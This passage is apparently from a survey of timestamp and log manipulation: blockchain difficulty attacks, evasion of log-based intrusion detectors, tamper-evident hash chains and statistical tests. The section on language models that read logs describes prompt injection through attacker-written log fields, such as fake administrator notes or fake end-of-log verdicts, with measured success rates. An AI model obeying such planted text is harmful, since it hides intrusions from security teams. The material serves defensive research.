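- The difficulty can change by at most a factor of four at a time.

But a block's timestamp may be earlier than that of the block before it.

### The time-warp weakness

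If consecutive periods overlapped by one block, these limits alone would keep miners from lengthening the measured span by more than two hours. The periods don't overlap, because of a programming error. Lau (2018) explains in *Getting around to fixing the timewarp attack* that the software measures from the first block of the current period when it should measure from the last block of the previous one. No measurement includes the interval between these two blocks, so miners can set the time back there without shortening any measured span.

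A group with most of the computing power could exploit this by giving nearly all its blocks the earliest permitted timestamps. These need to rise by only one second every six blocks, or about 336 seconds per period. The group gives the true time only to the last block of each period. One late timestamp among 11 doesn't change the median, so the next period can start with an early timestamp again. Each measured span then covers almost all the time since the attack began.

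The table shows such an attack, assuming that all miners take part and their computing power stays constant. The figures leave out the few minutes by which the early timestamps rise. The difficulty before the attack is 1.

| Period | Real duration (days) | First timestamp (day) | Last timestamp (day) | Difficulty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| 2 | 14 | 0 | 28 | 0.5 |
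| 3 | 7 | 0 | 35 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0 | 37.8 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 38.8 | 0.027 |

After 39 days, miners would find a block about every 16 seconds instead of every ten minutes. They would collect new coins scheduled for future miners.

In *Getting around to fixing the timewarp attack*, Maxwell (2018) wrote that developers had known about the weakness since about 2012 and that he had demonstrated it on a test network. According to Bitcoin Optech's *Time warp*, developers have not treated it as urgent because the attack needs the cooperation of many miners and takes about a month to prepare in public view.

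### The proposed repair

*Consensus Cleanup* (Poinsot and Corallo, 2025) proposes a repair known as BIP 54, which also fixes several unrelated problems. Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue Consensus Cleanup* describes the proposal's two timestamp rules. The first block of a period may not be timestamped more than two hours before the last block of the previous period, and the last block of a period may not be timestamped before its first.

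Under the first rule, miners could add at most two hours to each measured span of 14 days, so blocks would arrive only about 0.6 percent too fast. An earlier proposal allowed ten minutes instead of two hours. A stricter limit leaves attackers less room but makes the network more likely to reject an honest miner's block.

The second rule responds to a variant of the attack in which some periods appear to have a negative length. As *Zawy's alternating timestamp attack* (2024) explains, the software treats a negative length as half a week, so the difficulty rises by at most a factor of four. In a worked example, an attacker with about half the computing power reduces the difficulty to a quarter after four weeks and to a sixteenth after five. Some of the example's timestamps are weeks ahead of the real time, so the attacker would have to withhold the blocks until other computers would accept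 them.

BIP 54 was still a draft in 2026. In February, it became active on Bitcoin Inquisition, software for testing proposed changes, according to an announcement quoted in *BIP 54 active on Bitcoin Inquisition* (Lopp, 2026). In July, a developer submitted code for Bitcoin's main software that enables the new rules only in a private test mode. *Implement BIP 54 (Consensus Cleanup) without mainnet activation* (darosior, 2026) leaves open whether the real network will ever adopt them.

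One objection is that the repair could rule out early timestamps, which some developers want to keep as an option because Bitcoin's timestamp field will run out of numbers in 2106. Josh, a participant in the developers' discussion, suggested as a compromise that the new rule expire at a certain block.

### The attacks on Verge in 2018

Attackers have used false timestamps to lower the mining difficulty of Verge, a cryptocurrency smaller than Bitcoin. Cryptonewz (2018) reports that Verge's software adjusted the difficulty about every two hours, compared with every two weeks in Bitcoin. Frequent adjustment helps the difficulty keep up as miners join or leave, but it also gives each timestamp more influence, so an attack takes hours instead of weeks.

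Verge accepted timestamps that were up to two hours off. In April 2018 an attacker gave a block a timestamp one hour in the past and the next block the correct time. The software calculated that an hour had passed between them and lowered the mining difficulty. By repeating this, the attacker could mine blocks much faster.

Verge also used five mining algorithms, which should have prevented anyone from dominating the network with just one. According to Sophos' *Hacker mines up to $1 million in Verge after exploiting major bug* (2018), the false timestamps let the attacker use only one of them, Scrypt. The attack therefore needed far less computing power than an attack on the whole network normally would.

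A mining pool administrator noticed the attack and described it on a forum after it had gone on for three hours. The developers ended the attack with a software change that older versions rejected. CryptoGlobe's *Verge XVG developers launch hard fork after 51% attack* (2018) calls this an "accidental" split of the network. The attacker may have gained as much as $1 million.

Despite the patch, an attacker used false timestamps again in May, this time with two algorithms, and mined about 50,000 blocks. Coin Bureau's *Verge (XVG) Suffers a Severe Miner Network Attack* puts the gain at about 35 million coins, worth $1.7 million at the time.

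### False timestamps on Ethereum and its offshoots

On Ethereum, a miner could profit from a false timestamp without lowering the difficulty for everyone. Ethereum relied on mining until September 2022 and adjusted its difficulty with every block. In the simplest case, the difficulty rose by 1/2048 if a block was timestamped less than 9 seconds after the previous one, and stayed the same if the gap was 9 to 17 seconds. When two miners found competing blocks, the network kept the chain with the higher total difficulty, so a miner could gain an advantage by making the gap look shorter than 9 seconds.

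Suppose an honest miner finds a block 12 seconds after the previous one. Two seconds later, a dishonest miner finds a competing block but gives it a timestamp of 8 seconds. The second block has a slightly higher difficulty, so the network replaces the honest miner's block with it and the dishonest miner gets the full reward. To do this, the dishonest miner has to solve a puzzle that is 0.05 percent harder.

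Yaish, Stern and Zohar presented evidence that an Ethereum mining pool, a group of miners who share their rewards, set false timestamps for profit. *Timestamp Manipulation* (2025) extends this research with two new attacks. It also takes into account that a false timestamp can raise the difficulty of later blocks, which affects whether the attacker's block stays in the chain.

Block timestamps are public, so anyone can check them for manipulation. Under this rule, a dishonest pool would have unusually many blocks stamped just under 9 seconds after the previous one and unusually few just over. *Timestamp Manipulation* examined 311,186 blocks from Ethereum and two offshoots that still use mining, Ethereum Classic and EthereumPoW. Four large pools had timestamps that fit one of the new attacks. The evidence was strongest for a pool on Ethereum Classic, whose profit was very close to what the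 theory predicts.

A slow clock could also make a pool's timestamps false, but it would shift all of them by about the same amount. A miner who manipulates timestamps for profit changes only those where an earlier time raises the difficulty.

Ethereum ended the problem on its own network in 2022 by replacing mining with proof of stake, in which participants deposit coins to take part. On Ethereum Classic and EthereumPoW, miners still write the timestamps used to set the mining difficulty.

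## Detectors that read system and login logs

Computers on a company's network record what an intruder does. The intruder can change those records or act in ways that look harmless even when recorded accurately. Researchers have tested both approaches against programs that search logs for signs of a break-in.

### From log lines to events

A log consists of lines of text that programs print as they run. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) turns each line into an event by separating its fixed wording from the values in it. "Took 10 seconds to build instance" becomes an event with the value 10 and the type "Took * seconds to build instance", which serves as its mark. DeepLog also stores the time since the previous entry. When several tasks write to the same log, the lines can be sorted into separate sequences using an identifier they contain, such as a data block number.

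DeepLog trains an LSTM on log sequences from normal operation. The network uses the last few event types to estimate how likely each type is to come next, and DeepLog raises an alarm if the actual event isn't among the most likely ones. For each event type, a separate model predicts the values in the log entry, including the time since the previous event, and flags unusually large errors. This lets DeepLog detect an attack that slows down a server without changing the order of events.

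Du and colleagues report almost 100 percent accuracy on logs from the Hadoop file system (HDFS), after training on less than 1 percent of the entries. But *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* tested five deep-learning detectors on four public datasets and found that they did not always work well. The results depended heavily on the choice of training data, the method of grouping log lines and the proportion of abnormal sequences.

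Other detectors build a provenance graph, which links programs, files and network connections. Each link represents a recorded event, such as a browser reading a file. *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) examines several of these detectors. Such a detector typically cuts the graph into small pieces, summarises them as a list of numbers and compares that list with lists from normal operation. A browser that writes a new file and then runs it as a program would produce unusual pieces.

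A simpler detector keeps a profile of when, where and on which devices a user usually logs in, and rates each new login by how much it differs from that profile.

### Four events in a login log

Suppose an employee normally logs in from Berlin between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., and the log contains these events under her name:

- 02:14:03, failed login
- 02:14:05, failed login
- 02:14:09, successful login
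- 02:14:30, payroll file opened

The table shows whether three changes to this sequence would alter what each detector computes. StreamSpot and Unicorn are two of the graph detectors. The table covers the case where nothing else happens between the four events, and it leaves out the gap before the first one.

| Detector | Events ten minutes apart | Successful login before the failures | Everything eight hours later |
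|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog, next event | No | Yes | No |
| DeepLog, elapsed time | Yes | Yes | No |
| StreamSpot | No | No | No |
| Unicorn | No | Only if the events fall into different steps | No |
| Profile of hours and places | No | No | Yes |

DeepLog's next-event model uses only the order of events, while its elapsed-time model uses the exact gaps between them. The profile uses the time of day but not the order. StreamSpot uses neither time nor order. Unicorn updates its summary after each batch of a fixed number of events (500 in the tests by Goyal and colleagues), so it can capture the order of batches but not the order of events within a batch.

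A detector can miss an intrusion even when it uses the right information. Legitimate users mistype passwords, so DeepLog would probably treat a successful login after two failures as normal. The profile would flag a login at 2 a.m., but not an attacker's login at 10 a.m. from the same city with a stolen password.

### Altering entries before the detector reads them

*Real-Time Evasion Attacks against Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection from Distributed System Logs* (Herath, Yang and Yan, 2021) assumes a record-tampering attacker, who can intercept log entries on their way to the detector and replace or drop them. The attacker has to decide on each entry immediately, without knowing the next ones, and can't change entries the detector has already read.

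The attacks targeted DeepLog and an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error means the input is unusual. Both detectors read ten log entries at a time and flagged a whole session if any group of ten looked abnormal. One dataset contained about 24 million HDFS log entries of 29 types. The other, DATAVIEW, contained 14,362 sequences from a scientific computing system, with 104 entry types and artificial anomalies.

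In the grey-box attack, the substitute model shared only the detector's design. In the black-box attack, each detector served as the substitute for the other.

| Data and detector | Abnormal sessions detected, no attack (%) | Fall, white-box | Fall, grey-box | Fall, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS, DeepLog | 91 | About 80 | 50 | 17 |
| HDFS, autoencoder | 100 | About 60 | 47 | 46 |
| DATAVIEW, DeepLog | 100 | 100 | About the same as white-box | 33 |
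| DATAVIEW, autoencoder | 100 | About 87 | About the same as white-box | 73 |

The paper doesn't specify whether most of these drops are in percentage points or relative to the original rate, but the difference is small because the original rates were close to 100 percent.

DeepLog was much harder to fool with a substitute model of a different design, but the grey-box and black-box attacks lowered the autoencoder's detection rate on HDFS by almost the same amount. Keeping the choice of detector secret would therefore have helped a company a lot if it used DeepLog, but hardly at all if it used this autoencoder.

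The white-box attacks changed few entries. An HDFS session has 25 entries on average, and the attacks altered an average of 1.6 to fool DeepLog and 3.1 to fool the autoencoder. Each decision took less than a millisecond.

DeepLog may have been vulnerable partly because it accepts several possible next events. On HDFS it accepted any of the nine most likely event types at each step, nearly a third of the 29 types. A stricter limit would leave the attacker fewer choices but cause more false alarms. The loose limit can't be the whole explanation, because on DATAVIEW DeepLog accepted only 17 of 104 types and the white-box attack still hid every abnormal session.

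Neither detector used timestamps in these tests. DeepLog's elapsed-time model might have detected a dropped entry from the longer gap it left, but the study didn't test this. Protecting the integrity of entries in transit would stop the attack, unless the attacker controls the machine that sends or receives them.

### Surrounding an attack with normal activity

Goyal and colleagues assume the log is accurate. Their attacker has already taken over a program on the victim's computer and adds activity that resembles what the computer normally does, leaving the harmful actions unchanged. The researchers tested five graph detectors, three of which they had to rebuild from published descriptions, and none detected any of the disguised attacks.

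The first dataset contains recordings of a browser attack and ordinary activities such as reading news and watching videos. The second comes from an exercise by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which professional testers broke into a small network. The table shows how many events the attacker had to add to evade three of the detectors.

| Detector | What its summary contains | Browser data | DARPA data |
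|---|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | All pieces of the graph, with equal weight | 250,000 to 300,000 | 80,000 |
| Unicorn | How often each piece occurs, updated in steps | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| ProvDetector | The 20 most unusual chains of events | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Choosing better activity to imitate reduced the number of events for StreamSpot on the browser data to 40,000. Even 300,000 events would not look excessive by count alone, because an ordinary recording in that dataset has about 295,000.

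StreamSpot and Unicorn are vulnerable because they summarise all the activity together. The browser attack produced about 28,000 events on average. After the attacker added 300,000 others, the attack made up less than 9 percent of the total, so it had less influence on the summary. ProvDetector should prevent this dilution because it looks only at the most unusual activity. But it keeps a fixed number of chains of events, so an attacker can add rare but harmless chains that push the attack out of the summary. The attacker needs few events to do this, and Goyal and colleagues expect that they would need no more in a much longer log.

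All three detectors also limit how far they follow a chain of events, so they don't connect the imitated activity to the program through which the intruder entered, even though the full graph contains this connection.

The 100 percent success rate comes from tests on more than 100 attack recordings, but 100 of these were repetitions of the same browser attack, and the DARPA data contributed only one intrusion. The results are strong evidence of a weakness in these designs, but they don't show that attackers can hide every kind of intrusion this way.

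The attacker did not need exact knowledge of the detector. Goyal and colleagues changed an important setting in each of three detectors without adapting the attack. The attack still worked every time, except with one ProvDetector setting, where it worked 86 percent of the time. In a live test, the attacker knew that the victim used Firefox but not which websites they visited. None of the three detectors raised an alarm, though ProvDetector ranked some of the imitated browsing among the most unusual activity.

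*METANOIA* (2025), which presents another graph detector, argues that such evasion isn't straightforward because the attacker must understand both the victim's normal activity and the detector. The live test suggests that a rough understanding can be enough. But a general-purpose attack program that Goyal and colleagues tried for comparison failed to evade StreamSpot even after seven days, so attacks designed for other kinds of graph may work poorly against these detectors.

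Goyal and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that detectors should judge individual programs, files or small parts of the graph, where activity added elsewhere would have less influence. *MirGuard* (2025) presents a detector designed to withstand manipulation of the graph. Dilution also affects newer detectors that don't use graphs. *NLLog* (2026) rewrites log entries as ordinary language and represents each session by a weighted average. Its tests show that padding a session with normal activity can hide an attack.

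### Attacks spread over weeks

An intruder can also avoid detection by waiting between harmful actions. In tests by Herath and colleagues, the DeepLog model read log entries in windows of ten. If an account produces 100 entries a day and the intruder adds one harmful entry a day, no window contains two of them. In the earlier Hawkes example, an event's influence would also be almost gone after a day.

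Keeping events in a graph for months doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a detector that summarises the whole graph compares a few harmful events with months of normal ones.

The same applies to a simple detector that counts unusual events, such as logins from a new device. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, and each averages three harmless unusual events in 30 days, at random times. An intruder uses one employee's account and causes five more.

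| When the five events occur | Period counted | Events needed for an alarm | Honest employees flagged in 30 days | Chance of detecting the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one hour | 1 hour | 5 | Practically none | 100% |
| Spread over 30 days | 30 days | 5 | About 1,850 | 100% |
| Spread over 30 days | 30 days | 8 | About 120 | 58% |

Five unusual events almost never happen by chance within one hour, but more than 18 percent of honest employees reach five over 30 days. Raising the threshold to eight reduces that share to 1.2 percent, but the detector then misses the intruder unless the real employee causes at least three unusual events in the same period. Even at the higher threshold, only about one alarm in 200 would concern the intruder, because there are 9,999 honest employees and one compromised account.

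A false-alarm rate of 1.2 percent is realistic, since the detectors that Herath and colleagues tested flagged between 0.2 and 6 percent of normal sessions before any attack. Real employees would probably cause more false alarms than the example suggests, because unusual events tend to cluster, for instance when someone travels or changes jobs.

Longer windows also take more computation. According to Du and colleagues, they slow DeepLog down but don't reduce its accuracy in predicting the next event, since the network can learn to ignore old entries. A company can combine short and long windows, as banks do when they count payments, and treat alarms from the long windows as less urgent, but it still needs people to investigate them.

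A detector can also learn to classify slow activity as normal. METANOIA keeps learning during operation and replays earlier data to retain old patterns. The METANOIA paper acknowledges that this makes the system more sensitive to poisoning. NLLog calculates its word statistics from an initial clean period and keeps them fixed. This protects them from later contamination, but an update to the company's software could make them outdated.

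### Language models that read logs

Security teams increasingly use language models to classify log entries, summarise incidents and recommend a response. An outsider can write part of what these models read. Someone who tries to log in chooses the username, and the log records it even if the login fails. Web addresses and the text a browser sends to identify itself also end up in logs. An attacker can therefore put an instruction to the model in the same entry that records the attack, without access to the log itself. This is a form of prompt injection.

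In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often this works. For each test, they generated 200 artificial log entries and added text to the 120 malicious ones. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. An attack succeeded if the model labeled a malicious entry harmless, wrote a summary that left out or played down the malicious activity, or recommended doing nothing.

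Plain commands to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification, and text made to look encoded had no effect on any task. Text that imitated a note from a security administrator was more successful, as was text that imitated the end of the log followed by a verdict of harmless. The table gives the success rates of these two kinds of text in percent.

| Task and added text | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked, suspicious phrases removed | Marked, only fixed answers allowed |
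|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false administrator's note | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Classification, false end of log | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summary, false administrator's note | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summary, false end of log | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Recommendation, false administrator's note | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Recommendation, false end of log | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

The failed attacks are a useful control. When the added text was made to look encoded, the model classified none of the malicious entries as harmless, so it could recognise the attacks if the text didn't affect its classification.

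Summaries were the most vulnerable. Without a defence, the false end of the log almost always produced a misleading summary, but the model never explicitly labelled the entry as harmless. A program that checked only for such labels would have missed all of these cases.

Pandey and Bhujang report that allowing only fixed answers was the strongest defence, lowering the average attack success rate from 26.6 to 11.8 percent. But these averages include two kinds of text that hardly ever worked. For the two effective kinds, allowing only fixed answers lowers the average from about 51 to 24 percent, and removing suspicious phrases lowers it to 23 percent. Neither defence is reliable enough for a model that decides alone which alerts people see.

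The results tables also don't show how often the model wrongly flagged the 80 harmless entries in each test. A defence could look good just by making the model label more entries malicious, which would give the security team more false alarms.

The measurements cover one small, older model and artificial logs, so they can't be applied directly to current products. Such results can also become outdated quickly. Pandey and Bhujang compared the real model with a simulated one based on earlier research. The simulation predicted that plain commands would hide 92 percent of malicious entries from an undefended classifier, but the real model resisted all of these commands. An attacker who can see the model's answers and try again might succeed more often than the experiment did with fixed texts.

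The study recommends showing the model and the analyst which fields an outsider could have written. The model should be required to cite the specific fields that support a harmless verdict, and should recommend inaction only if a program can check the evidence for it. For serious alerts, the model should advise a person, who makes the decision. These measures go further than the simple defences in the experiment, and the study doesn't measure their effect.

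### Does evading one detector defeat the whole defence?

Companies rarely depend on a single detector. An intruder who evades a graph detector may still trigger an alarm based on login times, network traffic or a fixed rule. If three detectors each missed half of all attacks independently, only one attack in eight would get past all three. This calculation assumes that the detectors' misses are independent, which the studies partly support.

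In tests by Herath and colleagues, DeepLog caught most of the attacks designed for the autoencoder, but the autoencoder caught a smaller share of those designed for DeepLog. They suggest choosing a detector at random for each session, but add that an attacker who knew about this could prepare for all the detectors. They didn't test the defense or the attack against it.

Goyal and colleagues tested StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector together on the DARPA intrusion. None of their three strategies, used alone, evaded all three detectors. The strategy for Unicorn also worked against StreamSpot, but ProvDetector still raised an alarm. One combination of two strategies evaded all three, so adding detectors made the attack harder but did not stop it.

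These three detectors read the same record of activity on one computer and look for deviations from normal behaviour. A layered defence that uses several sources of information should be harder to evade, though neither study tests one. Fixed rules are a useful addition because extra harmless events don't cancel a match with a forbidden action. But Goyal and colleagues note that such rules produce many false alarms, and that overloaded staff may not investigate genuine alarms, as happened in the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target.

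A language model that summarises the alerts from every layer of detectors could weaken the protection those layers provide. If text in one log entry leads the model to describe an incident as harmless, the analyst may never look at the other detectors' alarms. Showing those alarms next to the summary would preserve that protection.

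## Detecting altered logs with chained hashes and statistical tests

An intruder who gains administrator rights on a computer can delete or change its log entries, which misleads the detectors that read the log and the people who investigate alarms. Cryptographic hashes can reveal that someone changed an entry after the computer stored it, and statistical tests can find event times that look unusual for that system.

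### How common is record tampering?

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of methods that intruders have used. Its entry on cleared Windows logs, in *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), lists 43 groups, campaigns and programs, up from 34 in a 2024 version. The additions include the ransomware programs Qilin and RansomHub. The list grows as more cases are reported, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean there is more tampering.

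Clearing a whole log is conspicuous because Windows then records a new event saying so. MITRE ATT&CK's *Indicator Removal* (2017), revised in May 2026, describes more careful intruders, who delete or alter only the entries that could give them away and leave enough of the others for the activity to look normal. This is the closest parallel in the field to PERMTPP's small, selected changes, although the intruders presumably rely on experience to choose which entries to change.

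Intruders also change the times that a computer stores for each file, often copying them from legitimate files in the same folder. MITRE ATT&CK's *Indicator Removal* (2020) lists 59 examples. In one recent case, an intruder in Mexican government systems had the coding assistant Claude Code preserve the original times of files. The false times in another example, the malware Misdat, come from the programming tool its developers used, not from an attempt to hide something.

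Investigators often merge file times and log entries into one event sequence, where a false file time puts an event in the wrong place. Windows keeps two sets of times for each file. A mismatch between them can expose the change, so some intruders change both.

The security company Mandiant gives figures for its 2025 investigations in the appendix to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026):

| What investigators found | Share (%) |
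|---|---|
| Removal of traces of any kind | 24.8 |
| Deleted files | 15.5 |
| Cleared Windows logs | 4.6 |
| Disabled Windows logging | 4.4 |
| Changed file times | 3.2 |
| Cleared Linux or Mac logs | 0.5 |

Nearly all the percentages in the appendix fit whole numbers out of 412, which is probably the number of investigations. If so, 19 involved cleared Windows logs and 13 involved changed file times. The figures include only tampering that investigators noticed. A single altered entry is much harder to spot than an empty log, so the table probably undercounts careful tampering.

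Logs are often missing for reasons other than tampering. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Missing logs affected between 29 and 59 percent of them, ranking below a lack of multifactor authentication (59 percent) and above unprotected systems (29 percent). Most often, the logs were simply unavailable. Retention problems doubled within a year, mostly because of firewalls that keep entries for only seven days or even 24 hours.

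According to IT-Online, an earlier Sophos study found that logs were missing in nearly 42 percent of cases from January 2022 to mid-2023, and that criminals had disabled or wiped them in 82 percent of those, or about a third of all cases. The two studies are hard to compare because 69 percent of the newer cases came from customers whose systems Sophos already monitored. A missing log is weak evidence of tampering by itself.

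### A hash chain with four entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a fixed-length number, called a hash. For a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each log entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash.

The four events from the login log in the previous section show how this works. To keep the arithmetic short, we encode each entry as ten times the seconds after 02:14, plus 1 for a failed login, 2 for a successful one or 3 for an opened file. The toy hash is the remainder after dividing (7 × previous hash + entry number) by 97, starting from a previous hash of 0. Suppose an intruder changes the time of the second entry from 02:14:05 to 02:14:07.

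| Entry | Entry number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 02:14:03, failed login | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 2. 02:14:05, failed login | 51, changed to 71 | 74 | 94 |
| 3. 02:14:09, successful login | 92 | 28 | 71 |
| 4. 02:14:30, payroll file opened | 303 | 14 | 24 |

If an intruder shifts the timestamp of entry 2 by two seconds, the hashes of that entry and every later one change. If the intruder leaves the original hashes in the log, anyone who recalculates them will find a mismatch at entry 2.

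The intruder can also recalculate the hashes, because the function is public. The altered log would then pass the check with the hashes 31, 94, 71 and 24. Only someone who had kept the original last hash, 14, could notice the change. A hash chain therefore needs either a secret that the intruder can't obtain or a copy of the latest hash stored where the intruder can't change it.

### Replacing and erasing keys

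The secret can be a key that the computer includes in each hash. An intruder who takes over the computer will find the current key, so the computer must not keep the old ones. It uses key K₁ for the first entry, calculates K₂ as the hash of K₁, and erases K₁. It replaces the key in the same way after every entry.

An intruder who breaks in just after entry 3 finds only K₄. Because the hash function is impractical to reverse, the intruder can't calculate K₁, K₂ or K₃, and so can't alter the first three entries without detection. An auditor who stored K₁ on another machine can calculate all the later keys and check the whole log. The auditor has to be trustworthy, because anyone with K₁ can also forge the log from the beginning.

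From entry 4 onwards, the intruder can write whatever they like. They can also delete entry 3, but if they then continue with K₄, the auditor will notice that the entry for K₃ is missing. To avoid this, the intruder would have to stop logging, so that the log looks as if the computer had crashed.

### Trees, outside timestamps and write-once storage

Hash chains are slow to check because showing that an old entry belongs to a log with a known last hash requires the operator to supply data for every later entry. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) proposed a tree of hashes instead.

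For a log with four entries, the computer hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d. It then combines a and b into one hash, c and d into another, and those two into a single top hash. An auditor who has the top hash can check entry 2 with a proof made of two more hashes, a and the combined hash of c and d. Each doubling of the log adds about one hash to the proof. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimate that the proof takes 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a chain.

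An auditor can also use the tree to verify that today's log still contains yesterday's. If the auditor saved the top hash when the log had only two entries, that hash is the combined hash of a and b, and it must reappear in the new tree. Auditors need to compare their top hashes with one another, because a dishonest operator could otherwise show each of them a different log.

Neither a chain nor a tree checks whether the times in the entries are true, but an outside time-stamping service can help. Suppose the computer sends its latest hash to the service every hour. The service signs the hash together with the current time, and the computer writes the signed answer into the log. If the service has the right time, for instance through authenticated time messages, any entry between the 02:00 and 03:00 answers must have entered the chain within about that hour. An entry there with a time of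 23:00 would be suspicious.

If the service stamps the log hourly, an intruder who falsifies a time before sealing can still move it within the hour without conflicting with the stamps. In the earlier Hawkes example, a shift of 48 minutes was enough to avoid an alarm, so hourly stamps could be too coarse. Stamping every minute would allow only much smaller shifts.

Hashes reveal damage to a log but can't restore the original entries. Write-once storage preserves them by blocking overwriting and deletion until a set date. A simpler step is to send entries to another machine. MITRE ATT&CK recommends forwarding events automatically and with as little delay as possible. Mandiant adds that the central system should raise an alarm if a source stops sending entries, which would also make it harder to cut off the end of a log unnoticed.

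### What a sealed log can still get wrong

A hash chain can be used to check whether a log entry has changed since it was recorded, but not whether it was correct when recorded. If a computer's clock is three minutes slow, the logged times will be wrong even if the chain passes verification.

The end of a chain is also vulnerable. If the intruder deletes the fourth entry in the example, the remaining hashes, 31, 74 and 28, are all correct. Only someone who has the hash 14 or knows that there should be a fourth entry can detect the deletion.

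Entries are also exposed before the computer seals them, because they first wait briefly in memory. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella et al., 2020) showed that an intruder can gain control of the computer and remove the evidence of the break-in from memory before it reaches the protected log. The paper pointed out that earlier designs assumed an event is protected from the moment it happens.

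One remedy is to seal each event inside the core of the operating system as it occurs. Sealing slowed programs that produce many log entries by 8 to 11 percent. The seal protects the record of the break-in, but an intruder who controls the operating system can still invent later events.

### Rescaling the gaps between events

When an entry was false before it was sealed, its timing may be one of the few clues left. The statistical defence relies on a property of point processes. For each pair of neighbouring events, the analyst computes the area under the conditional intensity:

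wᵢ = ∫ λ(t) dt, from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

The rescaled gap between two consecutive events is the number of events the model predicts for the time between them. If the model is right, the rescaled gaps are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so about 63 percent should be shorter than 1 and about 14 percent longer than 2.

This example uses the Hawkes process from the beginning, with a base rate of 0.2 per hour and a branching ratio of 0.8, and events at 5, 6, 6.5, 9.5 and 10 hours. Between 5 and 6 hours, the base rate contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 and the event at 5 hours contributes 0.8 × (1 − 0.37) = 0.51, so the rescaled gap is 0.71.

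| Interval (hours) | Actual length | Rescaled gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 5 to 6 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 6 to 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 6.5 to 9.5 | 3 | 1.99 |
| 9.5 to 10 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

The average rescaled gap is 0.93, close to 1. The longest wait, five hours, is ordinary because the model predicts few events when nothing has happened yet. After rescaling, the three-hour wait is longer than the five-hour one because it follows three events that should have triggered others. Five gaps are far too few to determine whether the log was altered, but nothing in the table looks abnormal.

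In practice, nobody knows the true intensity, so the analyst fits a model to past logs. Even normal sequences then deviate a little from the exponential distribution. Shchur and colleagues therefore compare each new sequence with the training sequences instead of the theoretical distribution. This makes the test more accurate, but if someone had already tampered with the training logs, similar tampering would pass as normal.

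### Why the usual tests miss some anomalies

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the observed and theoretical shares of values below each point and takes the largest difference. Analysts apply it to the rescaled gaps or to the rescaled event times, which should be spread evenly over the whole sequence.

The KS test on event times ignores the number of events, so it can miss a shortfall from an expected 100 events to 85 if those 85 are spread evenly. The KS test on gaps reacts only weakly to such a shortfall. Shchur and colleagues compared sequences of 85 and 115 events where the model expected 100, and neither test could distinguish them.

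The KS test on gaps can also miss a single long silence. Suppose one rescaled gap of 20 replaces 20 normal gaps in a sequence of 100. About 80 normal gaps remain, so the long one is little more than 1 percent of the gaps and hardly changes the distribution of gap lengths that the test examines. This probably explains why the test failed completely in a simulation where one of three computers went offline.

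The sum-of-squared-spacings statistic, the test with squared gaps from the opening section, gives long gaps much more weight:

ψ = (w₁² + w₂² + …) / V

V is the total rescaled length. In the five-gap example, the squares add up to 5.94 and V is 4.67, so ψ is 1.27. For long normal sequences, ψ is about 2, because the average square of an exponential variable with mean 1 is 2.

The long silence raises ψ from about 2 to (80 × 2 + 20²)/100 = 5.6. ψ also falls as the number of events rises. With an expected count of 100, its average is about 2.3 when 85 events occur and 1.7 when 115 occur. Perfectly regular events would give about 1.

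### Results on server logs

Shchur and colleagues tested the statistic on logs from Sock Shop, a small web shop that researchers use as a test system. They split one service's log into 30-second sequences with four types of entry, and trained the model on about 14 hours of normal operation. They then corrupted, duplicated or delayed data packets. The table gives the ROC AUC in percent, where 50 is no better than guessing.

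| Fault | KS test on times | KS test on gaps | Log-likelihood | Squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of packets corrupted | 57.4 | 62.1 | 75.9 | 95.5 |
| 10% of packets corrupted | 59.2 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| 1% of packets duplicated | 81.1 | 82.8 | 88.1 | 90.9 |
| Packets delayed, front end only | 95.6 | 98.9 | 90.9 | 97.6 |
| Packets delayed, all services | 99.8 | 94.7 | 96.1 | 99.6 |

The squared gaps were the only measure that scored above 90 percent for all five faults, and their advantage was largest when the tool corrupted 1 percent of packets. At least one KS test did slightly better than the squared gaps on delays, the faults that most resemble shifted timestamps. A fifth measure, a chi-squared test that counts events in equal stretches of rescaled time, also did slightly better on both delays but scored below 67 percent on both kinds of corruption.

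The table is based on less evidence than it appears to be. Each fault lasted ten minutes and produced 22 abnormal sequences, so each row probably describes a single episode. The researchers repeated the training five times but did not repeat the faults.

A high ROC AUC also doesn't guarantee few false alarms. With 1,668 training sequences, the strictest possible rule flags only values higher or lower than any seen in training. This rule would still flag about two in every 1,669 normal sequences, or one every seven hours. A company with hundreds of services would need longer training periods or a second check before anyone looked at the alarms.

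### Would either defence catch small, chosen shifts?

A hash chain detects any change made to an entry after it is sealed, provided an outside party holds a later hash, but it cannot detect changes made before sealing. The size of the change makes no difference in either case.

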